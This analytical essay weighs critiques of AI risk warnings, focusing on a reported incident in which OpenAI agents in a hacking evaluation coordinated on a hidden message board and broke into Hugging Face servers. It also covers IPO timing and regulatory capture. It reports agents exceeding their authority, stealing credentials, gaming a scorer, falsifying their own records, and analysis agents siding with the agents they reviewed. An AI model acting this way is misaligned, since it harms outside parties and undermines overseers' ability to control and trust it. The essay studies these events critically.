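Oli Buckley of Loughborough University made a better version of the argument, which Bode quotes approvingly in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*. Buckley was wary of the phrase "rogue AI". He said that OpenAI had given the models an objective and put them in an environment that rewarded successful hacking, and that they had pursued the objective too far rather than developed an agenda of their own.

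These descriptions predict different patterns. If the agents had been rebelling, there would be no particular reason for the trouble to concentrate in certain tasks. If they were pursuing a goal they could not reach by the permitted route, the trouble should concentrate in the hardest tasks. OpenAI's figures fit the second description closely. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved. Tasks from that group made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the improvised message board where they planned their cheating.

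Buckley's wording fits the pattern well, unlike "rogue". But a purely technical description, one that covered exposed passwords and loose permissions but not goals, could not have predicted the pattern either. Describing a model's goals is useful because it helps engineers anticipate where the next failure will occur, and it doesn't require believing that the model is conscious or bears a grudge.

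### The harm was trivial

Karl Bode came close to this argument when he called the breach "interesting, but definitely not HAL 9000", a reference to the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He quotes an analysis describing agents that took inefficient routes, repeated finished work and produced reams of incoherent text. Others have pointed to the agents' restraint. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web reports that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems was a dry run, which shows what a command would do without executing it.

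The damage was limited, but it was more than an embarrassment. OpenAI found that its agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and taken production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. The agents tried to alter one repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. Axios reports that agents could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

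Small harm is a good reason to dismiss an incident if something dependable kept the harm small. An agent in a sealed test with no valuable data cannot do much damage, and its failures there can be trivial. At Hugging Face, luck seems to have helped limit the harm. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running at about the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, two days after the agents had begun running commands on its servers.

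The agents' apparent restraint is hard to interpret. They were looking for information, and destroying servers would not have helped them find it. METR did not investigate whether they would have done something worse if it had been useful, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

### Earlier alarms came to nothing

Bode's title, *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, summarizes the argument that life went on after earlier warnings about AI, so the latest warning probably deserves no more attention than the others.

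A short run of false alarms rules out less than people tend to think. If one warning in four is real, ten in a row will still be false about 6 per cent of the time. Ignoring warnings because earlier ones were false is reasonable with a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast, but it assumes that the thing being warned about stays the same, and AI models change every few months. A warning that leads someone to fix a fault will also look like a false alarm afterwards. If Anthropic really has trained the blackmail out of Claude, a lack of real cases from now on would be weak evidence that the 2025 warning was unjustified.

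*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025), made a more careful argument from history. It compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the developers' intentions, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argued that the ape researchers had attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and it saw the same dangers in research on scheming. It called for better experiments and did not conclude that the risk was imaginary. AISI had an agent incident to report a year later.

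In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no real-world case of the behaviour in its experiment, which involved blackmail in an invented company. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all said that their agents exceeded their authority outside a test, so the claim that agents sometimes do this no longer depends on extrapolating from the experiment. Klonick, who dislikes the way people talk about existential risk, accepts that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication.

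OpenAI had its own earlier warnings. In May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Eight days later, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and OpenAI took it offline. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 11 July its agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

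### From disclosure to dispute: the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, when it had not yet been attributed to anyone, and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation. OpenAI made its first public statement on 21 July.

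The statement drew opposite complaints. Klonick thought it read like an advertisement for a powerful product. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru also called it branding, but said it underplayed how serious the matter was (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). In July, anyone judging between them had little evidence besides the two companies' announcements.

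More details came out gradually. Hugging Face published a technical account in late July, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also used four accounts on outside services. In August OpenAI said at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents in training had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, and that agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems after Hugging Face shut them out. On 26 August OpenAI published a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a joint one.

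The two reports agree on the main events. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells, played a smaller part. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Both reports attribute much of the behaviour to unsolvable tasks. Both also describe agents trying to falsify the records of their own actions, and found that they were almost always trying to fool the test's automated scorer. Neither report found much evidence that agents tried to deceive people.

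This agreement is weaker evidence than two separate investigations would provide. METR's work informed OpenAI's report, and both teams relied on records that OpenAI held. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI for the analysis. It also acknowledged that it was aware while negotiating the text that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but it stands by its conclusions.

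The reports differ over why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about the scorer. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out answers that would pass. But they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for a way to make the cheating seem legitimate. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

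Several things remain uncertain. METR could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. It was not asked whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words each, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. METR caught it making errors and siding with the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and could not rule out that it had lied.

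OpenAI made a version of the argument that the test was contrived when it called the attack an outlier, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The argument has some merit, because OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that its customers' models run with and let some agents work for far longer than its products allow. But OpenAI's own history of the incident begins on 8 May, when an agent doing a spreadsheet exercise could not open some files and tried to get around the block on internet access. That agent was not in a hacking test, and no message from another agent had prompted it.

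### How a human error and a system's choice can both be causes

The August reports weakened the argument about human error less than they weakened the others. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It had set unsolvable tasks, deliberately weakened its safeguards, and let the evaluation continue after an alert. Its training also contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI found cases in training where a model had earned a reward by exploiting its environment, which makes a model more likely to do so again.

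The agents can still be said to have chosen to attack, in the modest sense that they had more than one course open to them, compared the options in their written reasoning, and took one. METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined anyway because they expected the results to help the other agents. That reasoning may not be a complete record of what produced their behaviour. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. METR does not say why each of the others held back, but they had the same opportunity, so opportunity alone cannot explain the difference.

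In a later experiment, OpenAI gave models the same kind of hacking test, but with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its coding product. In preliminary results, the tendency to break into systems outside the test fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. How people at OpenAI set up the agents changed what the agents did when they met an obstacle, so a full explanation has to include both the people's decisions and the agents' behaviour.

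Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, similarly wrote in July that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. He also saw a risk that attributing intent to a model would excuse the people who built it. The law may not allow that excuse. Ilia Kolochenko, a data-protection lawyer quoted in The Next Web, expects the company operating an AI tool to be fully liable for any damage the tool does.

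### When reports overstate what a system did

Some of the coverage in July 2026 made the opposite error and overstated what had happened. The blogger ndurner, in *The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't*, collected headlines from that week. Deutsche Welle said a model "went rogue", *Time* asked how OpenAI had lost control of one, and Fortune wrote that the models had autonomously decided to hack another company. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor on OpenAI's safety systems, called the coverage abysmal. The computer scientist Alan Woodward, asked whether this was really a case of running amok, told Scientific American that it was not.

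Some of these phrases are more accurate than others. OpenAI had lost control by any ordinary standard, since its agents spent days inside another company's systems without its knowledge. "Autonomously decided" is defensible as long as readers understand that OpenAI had set the goal. "Went rogue" implies a revolt, but the evidence shows the agents were trying too hard to pass a test.

The most widely repeated error concerned the motive. Early reports, including those in Platformer and The Next Web, said the models had broken in to steal the answers to an exam. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* documents how the published accounts changed. One edit replaced a strong statement about the answer key with a weaker one about apparent connections. METR then found that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, which further weakened the original story, although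 OpenAI's report kept a version of it.

OpenAI's first statement also gave an exaggerated idea of which model was involved. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the statement mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" unreleased model. Readers could easily have concluded that the company's next product had escaped. In August OpenAI described the second model as a research prototype, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that it had never intended to release. Dubach records that OpenAI had meanwhile denied that Astra, its forthcoming flagship, was involved. However, in a separate test on 19 July, another model from the Astra family had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems.

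The numbers can also mislead. Nearly all of the "about 1,200 agents" were copies of a single model, rather than many different machines, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found falsified records in at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7 per cent. Every example it saw was a small experiment that was easy to spot, so the figure can suggest a larger cover-up than the examples show. METR also warned that the AI agents doing its analysis might "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination" of what they read.

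Accounts of the blackmail experiment have been careless in the same way. Fortune's May 2026 report began by saying that Claude had blackmailed users, although it went on to explain that the victim was a fictional executive. Anthropic's own write-up described the behaviour as the product of "deliberate strategic reasoning", a stronger claim about the model's inner workings than a count of threatening emails can support. Summerfield and colleagues warned against this habit.

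An early report can also be too reassuring. In late July, Fortune reported that the AI had not known it was hacking and was just completing a task. A month later, METR published reasoning in which agents acknowledged that they were exceeding their task and continued. Dubach argues that such revisions are not a failure of reporting, because a dated correction preserves what people knew at the time and why they changed their minds. He considers it a failure to change a claim without telling anyone.

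## The claim that warnings of danger advertise the product

When an AI company warns that its own technology is dangerous, many people see the warning as advertising. Some critics think a frightening model sells because it sounds powerful. Others think companies issue warnings to attract investors before going public, or that a company like Anthropic is selling its reputation for safety. These claims need separate tests, because evidence that supports one can count against another.

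### GPT-2 and "criti-hype"

The suspicion is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a passage in plausible English, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. Over the next nine months it published larger versions in stages, and when it released the largest, in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

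Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson cited the episode as a precedent in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times, April 2026). In her account, the only result of the eventual release was more curiosity about what OpenAI was building.

OpenAI had no commercial product in February 2019, so it was not trying to sell GPT-2 to anyone. But it set up a for-profit arm the following month, and Microsoft agreed to invest a billion dollars in July, so publicity would have helped it. A company seeking publicity and a company honestly unsure about misuse could both have released the model in stages and carried on when nothing bad happened, so an outsider could not have inferred much about OpenAI's motives from these events.

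In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. He had in mind academics and journalists who accept a company's account of how powerful its technology is, but present that power as a threat. For example, a critic who writes that a firm's software can control people's minds can help sell it. Other people have since applied the idea to companies that describe their own products as dangerous. That is a reasonable extension, but hype is exaggeration, so anyone who calls a warning criti-hype still has to show that the company overstated the danger, not just that it had a motive to.

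### Danger as a sign of power

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, the communication scholar Serazio (2026) argues that an industry this expensive has to be selling something extraordinary, and that nothing sounds more extraordinary than a technology that could end civilisation. He jokes that if AI can do that, it can surely handle some of your work emails. Jacob Coxon had insisted that his warning on leaving Anthropic was not a marketing stunt. Serazio replies that a warning can be sincere, and even correct, and still help to sell the technology, "intentional or not".

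Olson had made a similar argument about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software, including zero-day vulnerabilities, which the software's makers do not yet know about. In April 2026 Anthropic said the model was too dangerous to release generally and gave access only to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon. Under its Project Glasswing programme, technology firms would secure their software before Mythos became more widely available. Olson noted that the warning came with a slick video and that the company was preparing to sell shares. She also cited research going back to the 1940s which found that admitting an argument's weaknesses can make it more persuasive, especially to sceptical or educated people.

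Olson conceded that outsiders could hardly judge the Mythos warning without seeing the model. She objected more firmly to the industry's forecasts of mass unemployment, which she thought the labour statistics did not support.

Only some dangers imply that a product is useful. Skill at finding software flaws is worth money to people who defend networks as well as to people who attack them, so a warning about that skill also describes a useful product. A tendency to ignore instructions, however, is unlikely to attract buyers. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares, acknowledged that AI models could resist being shut down or even resort to blackmail, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

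Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes promote AI for organising a book club or helping with a eulogy. If the companies believed that fear sells, one would expect their advertisements to use it. His own evidence instead suggests that advertisers prefer to make AI look harmless, at least to the public. He could answer that the warnings are aimed at investors and corporate buyers, who do not choose software from television advertisements.

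Anthropic's prospectus for investors is better evidence on that point. It devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The rocket and AI company SpaceX had spent 38 of more than 250 pages on risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But the page count alone means little. Companies must disclose their risks, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common.

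Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering. He thought Anthropic was playing the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. The company was much more open about the power of its AI. Its core plan, as he reads it, is to have Claude help build its own successors, and it told investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Anthropic thus presented the power as an advantage and the danger as a liability, as a company would if it expected danger to put investors off.

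Anthropic also played down its own incidents. After Claude models hacked into outside systems during tests, the company wrote to Congress that the events were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. A company that wanted its models to look menacing would have had no reason to write that letter. Anthropic later retreated from it, as Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi).

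Serazio's claim therefore best fits warnings about what a model can do, such as the Mythos announcement. Even then, withholding the product was an expensive way to advertise it, because Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos for a time, though limiting access to Apple, Amazon and a few others does give a model some prestige.

### Warnings before a share listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. OpenAI announced the same step a week later. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies had spent that fortnight warning that AI was advancing too fast, and had also released their most powerful models yet.

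In an article carried by Daily Sabah, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, told reporters that the companies' talk of a possible slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing ...". This is close to the opposite of Serazio's argument. In Marcus's version, the companies want to look responsible because people might hesitate to buy shares in an industry that voters dislike. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, similarly told the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that he thought the calls for caution were meant to please investors before the listings and before the midterm elections, when the political mood could change.

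The table sets the main warnings and safety decisions beside the companies' steps towards a listing.

| Date | Warning or safety decision | Step towards a listing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | | Anthropic reportedly brings in a law firm |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause alone | |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts access to Mythos | |
| June 2026 | Both companies discuss slowing frontier AI | Both announce confidential filings |
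| August 2026 | | OpenAI's finance chief tells staff to expect a listing in 2027 |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei calls for a slowdown and Altman agrees | Altman rules out a listing in 2026 |
| October 2026 | | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| 19 November 2026 | | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

The June dates fit Marcus's suspicion well, but these companies warn often, and a company that issues a prominent warning every month will have issued one shortly before it files for a listing. To show that the listing caused the warnings, someone would have to track them over several years and find that they became more frequent or more alarming as the listing approached. The heads of both companies signed the extinction statement three years before either company filed. Daily Sabah notes that OpenAI has called since 2023 for an international authority with power to limit the growth of AI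 capabilities.

The warning that drew the most attention was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote when he posted it. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies and named METR as a candidate. He also warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

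Anthropic promised to bring in the evaluators whatever its rivals did, but it made the slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. In June it had proposed a temporary halt on the condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Daily Sabah reports that this condition is widely considered nearly impossible to meet soon. The company therefore gained any credit for proposing a slowdown without having to slow down. The unconditional promise to bring in evaluators was also vague. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now works for an evaluation group, told the Associated Press that it was "a little ambiguous" what embedded evaluators meant. He said the companies were choosing their own evaluators and setting the terms of the audits.

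On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not go public in 2026. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, reported the decision as a delay over safety. Altman told Fortune that a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade was unacceptable, and that OpenAI had a lot to do on safety first. This appears to be strong evidence against Marcus's claim, since a company that issued warnings to sell shares would be unlikely to put off selling them.

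The example of Sam Altman's decision against a 2026 IPO is weaker on a closer look. He may well have meant what he said about safety, but he had other reasons to wait. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027, though she left open an earlier date, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). The company had raised $122 billion in March, so it was in no hurry, and it was still courting private investors that autumn. Business Today's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount* reports that OpenAI was already considering a delay in June, when a sharp fall in SpaceX's shares had made the market look unsteady.

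People who follow share offerings expected the talk of catastrophe to make Anthropic's shares harder to sell. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how lawyers would word it. These were guesses made before the sale, but by people with experience of what investors like to hear.

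If Anthropic was warning mainly to prepare its listing, the warnings should have declined once it had sold its shares. There is some sign that they continued. According to a satirical post by therandomarchivist, in *We Did Warn You*, Amodei published a second part of his essay on 30 November, eleven days after trading began, and Altman and a colleague published a proposal to limit how intelligent AI may become. A satirical blog is not an ideal source for a date, eleven days is a short time, and a listed company has a share price to look after, so the test would be more telling after a year or two.

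### A reputation for safety as a brand

Anthropic has been open about its view that safety is good for business. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) recounts Amodei telling Fortune that companies want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that failing to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand. This commercial motive is compatible with the danger being real, since buyers who thought AI was harmless would have no reason to prefer a careful supplier.

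On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and racing to build AI that can improve itself. At least 80 people signed, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that Anthropic's leaders warn the public that self-improving AI could cause human extinction, but privately boast to investors that it is their "competitive advantage".

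Tegmark and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the risk of extinction very seriously. Other signers do not, including Steven Pinker, one of the sceptics about superintelligence whom Baum discussed in 2018, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. They could all sign the same text because it reports Anthropic's warnings without endorsing them, so it is not evidence that the danger is exaggerated or that it is real. Not every signer is disinterested, since Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the organisation had joined this "rare coalition".

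The record largely supports the charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges. In 2023 the company adopted a policy that promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without specified safeguards. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that Anthropic might therefore have to stop while its competitors carried on. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, which had made the policy famous, though other rules remained. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when Coxon resigned seven months later, the company defended itself by citing "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointing to the same policy.

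Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, in comments the institute reproduces, interpreted the change as Anthropic dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. The campaigner Elmore goes further in *Anthropic delenda est*, calling the company's whole approach safety washing. In her view, Anthropic has spread the idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it.

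Yet a company that cared only about its brand might have kept the pledge, at least until it was close to having to honour it. Abandoning it just before a listing made the company easy to criticise. Commercial pressure explains the decision better than branding. The decision is still evidence that Anthropic's safety commitments give way when they hurt its business, and investors or customers who relied on those commitments had a right to know that.

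Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Amodei gave opposing examples of Anthropic's conduct. Calvin listed the abandoned pledge, computing deals worth $500 billion, and the claim that Claude now leads 26 per cent of AI development tasks at the company. Amodei listed the delay of Mythos, strict filters on biology questions, a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and a clash with the US defence department, which wanted Anthropic to lift restrictions on how the department could use the models. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices cost Anthropic a good deal, although he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

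Choices that hurt a company's business are better evidence of sincerity than essays, because a company that wanted only the reputation would look for a less damaging way to get it. But these choices don't prove sincerity, since, as Amodei himself observed, one can suggest an ulterior motive for each item on his list.

Anthropic may keep racing because it does not believe its own warnings, or because it believes them but thinks its rivals will build the technology anyway. It has said that "you can't do safety from second place". A company with that view would both warn and race, so the racing is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. But it is relevant to whether the company is making the world safer, which is what Tegmark wants investors to ask.

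### What the share price can show

People may want to cite the figures from Anthropic's listing. The company sold its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic IPO Raises $81.3 Billion. Stock Soars, Then Slips. What Comes Next?* reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the sale price, while the Nasdaq index fell by 2.3 per cent that day. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion.

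Months of warnings, a long list of risks and a hostile open letter did not stop investors from buying. But nobody can tell from these numbers whether the warnings helped, hurt or made no difference, because Anthropic had also been growing very fast and was the first company devoted mainly to frontier AI whose shares the public could buy.

The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* gives more useful figures, because it records how prospective buyers valued the company as the listing approached. In early October they valued it at up to $2 trillion. They cut this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index fell by 6.4 per cent on 5 November. The stated causes of the cuts were the company's accounts and the wider market. The estimates began after Amodei's September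 essay, so they can't be used to compare valuations before and after it.

None of these figures measures the effect of a warning on sales, valuation or share prices. Before the listing, measuring this would have been difficult because private valuations change only when a company raises money. A researcher could now, in principle, compare the movement in Anthropic's shares with that of comparable technology shares on each day the company issues a warning. The method works only if the warning is a surprise and no other important news arrives that day. It would also miss any effect on customers, so a researcher would have to look for that in orders. Until there are such results, claims that warnings raise or lower a company's value remain guesses.

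### Scott Alexander's reply

On 15 October, the blogger Alexander (2026) answered the critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He called several accusations "clearly false", including the claims that warnings are hype and that companies want regulation to shut out smaller competitors. He argued that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders had the same worries before they had companies, and that plots like these "would be incredibly dumb".

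Alexander's evidence on experts includes a survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, and several individuals. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, also turned to activism. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. These people had no listing to promote, and some made sacrifices to speak. Alexander gives no matching survey of company staff, so he hasn't shown that outsiders are "just as" concerned. But his argument that people can reach this view without being paid for it doesn't require equal concern.

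This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the companies invented the danger, but it doesn't address the claim that they exploit it. Some of the people Alexander cites on the danger also support the critics' case against the companies. Kokotajlo thinks AI may well kill everyone, and he also told the Associated Press that the companies' recent talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to do something about it. Tegmark holds similar views on both points.

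The historical argument is stronger. Alexander presents a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, while working on OpenAI's very small safety team, he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he hoped the organisations building AI could be persuaded to cooperate. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might avert a catastrophic arms race. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

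Anthropic's commercial interests began in 2021, so they cannot have caused a belief that Amodei already held in 2013. His 2026 essay, which calls for companies to slow down together, continues something he had wanted for at least nine years. But the company could still use his belief for marketing, and a founder with a long and genuine history of worry would be well suited to lead a safety brand. The record from 2013 cannot explain why the company made a slick video about Mythos, or which dangers it chooses to stress and when. Nor is Amodei's record evidence about Brockman, who had other priorities, according to Hedley.

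A plot to advertise through warnings could be dumb, because the warnings annoy the White House, alarm some customers and give critics material. Rolfes, however, told the Associated Press, "It's genius and they're all going to make a lot of money." Both men may be overrating how much planning is involved. A company can fall into the habit of talking this way because journalists and investors respond to it, without anyone having worked out whether it is profitable. Businesspeople also do dumb things quite often, so a plan's being dumb is only modest evidence that nobody tried it.

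Alexander refutes the idea that warnings about AI are made up to raise share prices. His argument does not refute Serazio's claim, because that claim never depended on anyone's intentions. Nor does it answer the complaint that Anthropic's conduct falls short of its reputation.

### How to discount an interested witness

A little arithmetic shows how much a motive should matter. The numbers in this example are invented.

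Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. An engineer with nothing to gain examines it and reports that it is dangerous. Such engineers would report danger in 60 per cent of cases where it was real and in 10 per cent of cases where it was not, so the report is six times as likely if the danger is real. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 4, or a probability of 60 per cent.

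Suppose instead that the report comes from the company that makes the model, which benefits from alarm. The company would issue the warning in 90 per cent of cases where the danger was real, but also in 50 per cent of cases where it was not. The ratio falls from 6 to 1.8, and the probability that the danger is real is 31 per cent. Finally, suppose an outside team with its own access to the model finds the same danger, and this finding is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

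| Invented evidence | Ratio | Odds | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Disinterested report only | 6 | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| Company's report only | 1.8 | 1.8 to 4 | 31% |
| Company's report, then independent confirmation | 1.8 × 5 = 9 | 9 to 4 | 69% |

The company's commercial interest makes its warning much weaker evidence of danger, but the warning still raises the probability from 20 to 31 per cent. It would lower the probability only if the company were more likely to warn about safe models than about dangerous ones, and a wish for profit gives no reason to expect that.

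The outside team raises the probability to 69 per cent only if its evidence is independent. If it only repeated what the company told it, the ratio would be about 1 and the probability would stay at 31 per cent. Many real cases fall in between. METR, for example, relied on OpenAI's records in its work on the Hugging Face attack.

How much to discount a company's statements about danger also depends on what it is admitting. A company risks little by forecasting catastrophe, and the forecast may make its product look more impressive. Reporting that its own agents broke into somebody else's servers is riskier, because it can bring in the police, lawmakers and lawyers. Business Today describes growing scrutiny from lawmakers after the summer's incidents. Anthropic told its own investors that a serious incident at any frontier company could provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Companies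 have good reasons to keep such incidents quiet, so a disclosure deserves more trust than a forecast, at least about whether the event took place.

A financial interest in AI is as much a reason to discount reassurances as it is to discount warnings. Jensen Huang, who agreed with President Trump that there had been too much alarmism about AI, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies need. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

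## The claims of regulatory capture and of distraction from present harms

David Sacks and Yann LeCun accuse Anthropic of frightening governments into passing rules that would hold back its competitors. This would be regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Other critics think talk of human extinction instead helps the industry avoid rules on surveillance, weapons and job losses, where AI is already doing harm.

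### How a safety rule can protect large companies

Complying with a rule often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. An auditor has to learn how a developer trains and tests its models, no matter how many customers it has. Suppose an annual safety audit costs $2 million. The price and the three developers in the table are invented.

| Invented developer | Annual revenue | Trains a model with over 10^26 operations? | Audit as share of revenue, no exemption | With a $500 million revenue threshold | With a 10^26 computing threshold |
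|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $10 billion | Yes | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Small | $20 million | No | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Small but well funded | $20 million | Yes | 10% | 0 | 10% |

With no exemption, the audit costs the small developers a share of revenue 500 times as large. A revenue threshold exempts both of them. A computing threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model, so it would still cover a new company with rich investors and few customers, but such a company can probably afford the audit. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and a $2 million audit would add at most 2 per cent to that cost.

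Companies can also gain an advantage by helping to write the tests, and thresholds do less to prevent that. Officials who want to know what a safe model looks like have to ask people who have built one, and most of those people work for a handful of companies. They may recommend, in good faith, whatever their employer already does. A smaller developer with different methods would then have to change them once it grew past the threshold.

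### The charge against Anthropic and its reply

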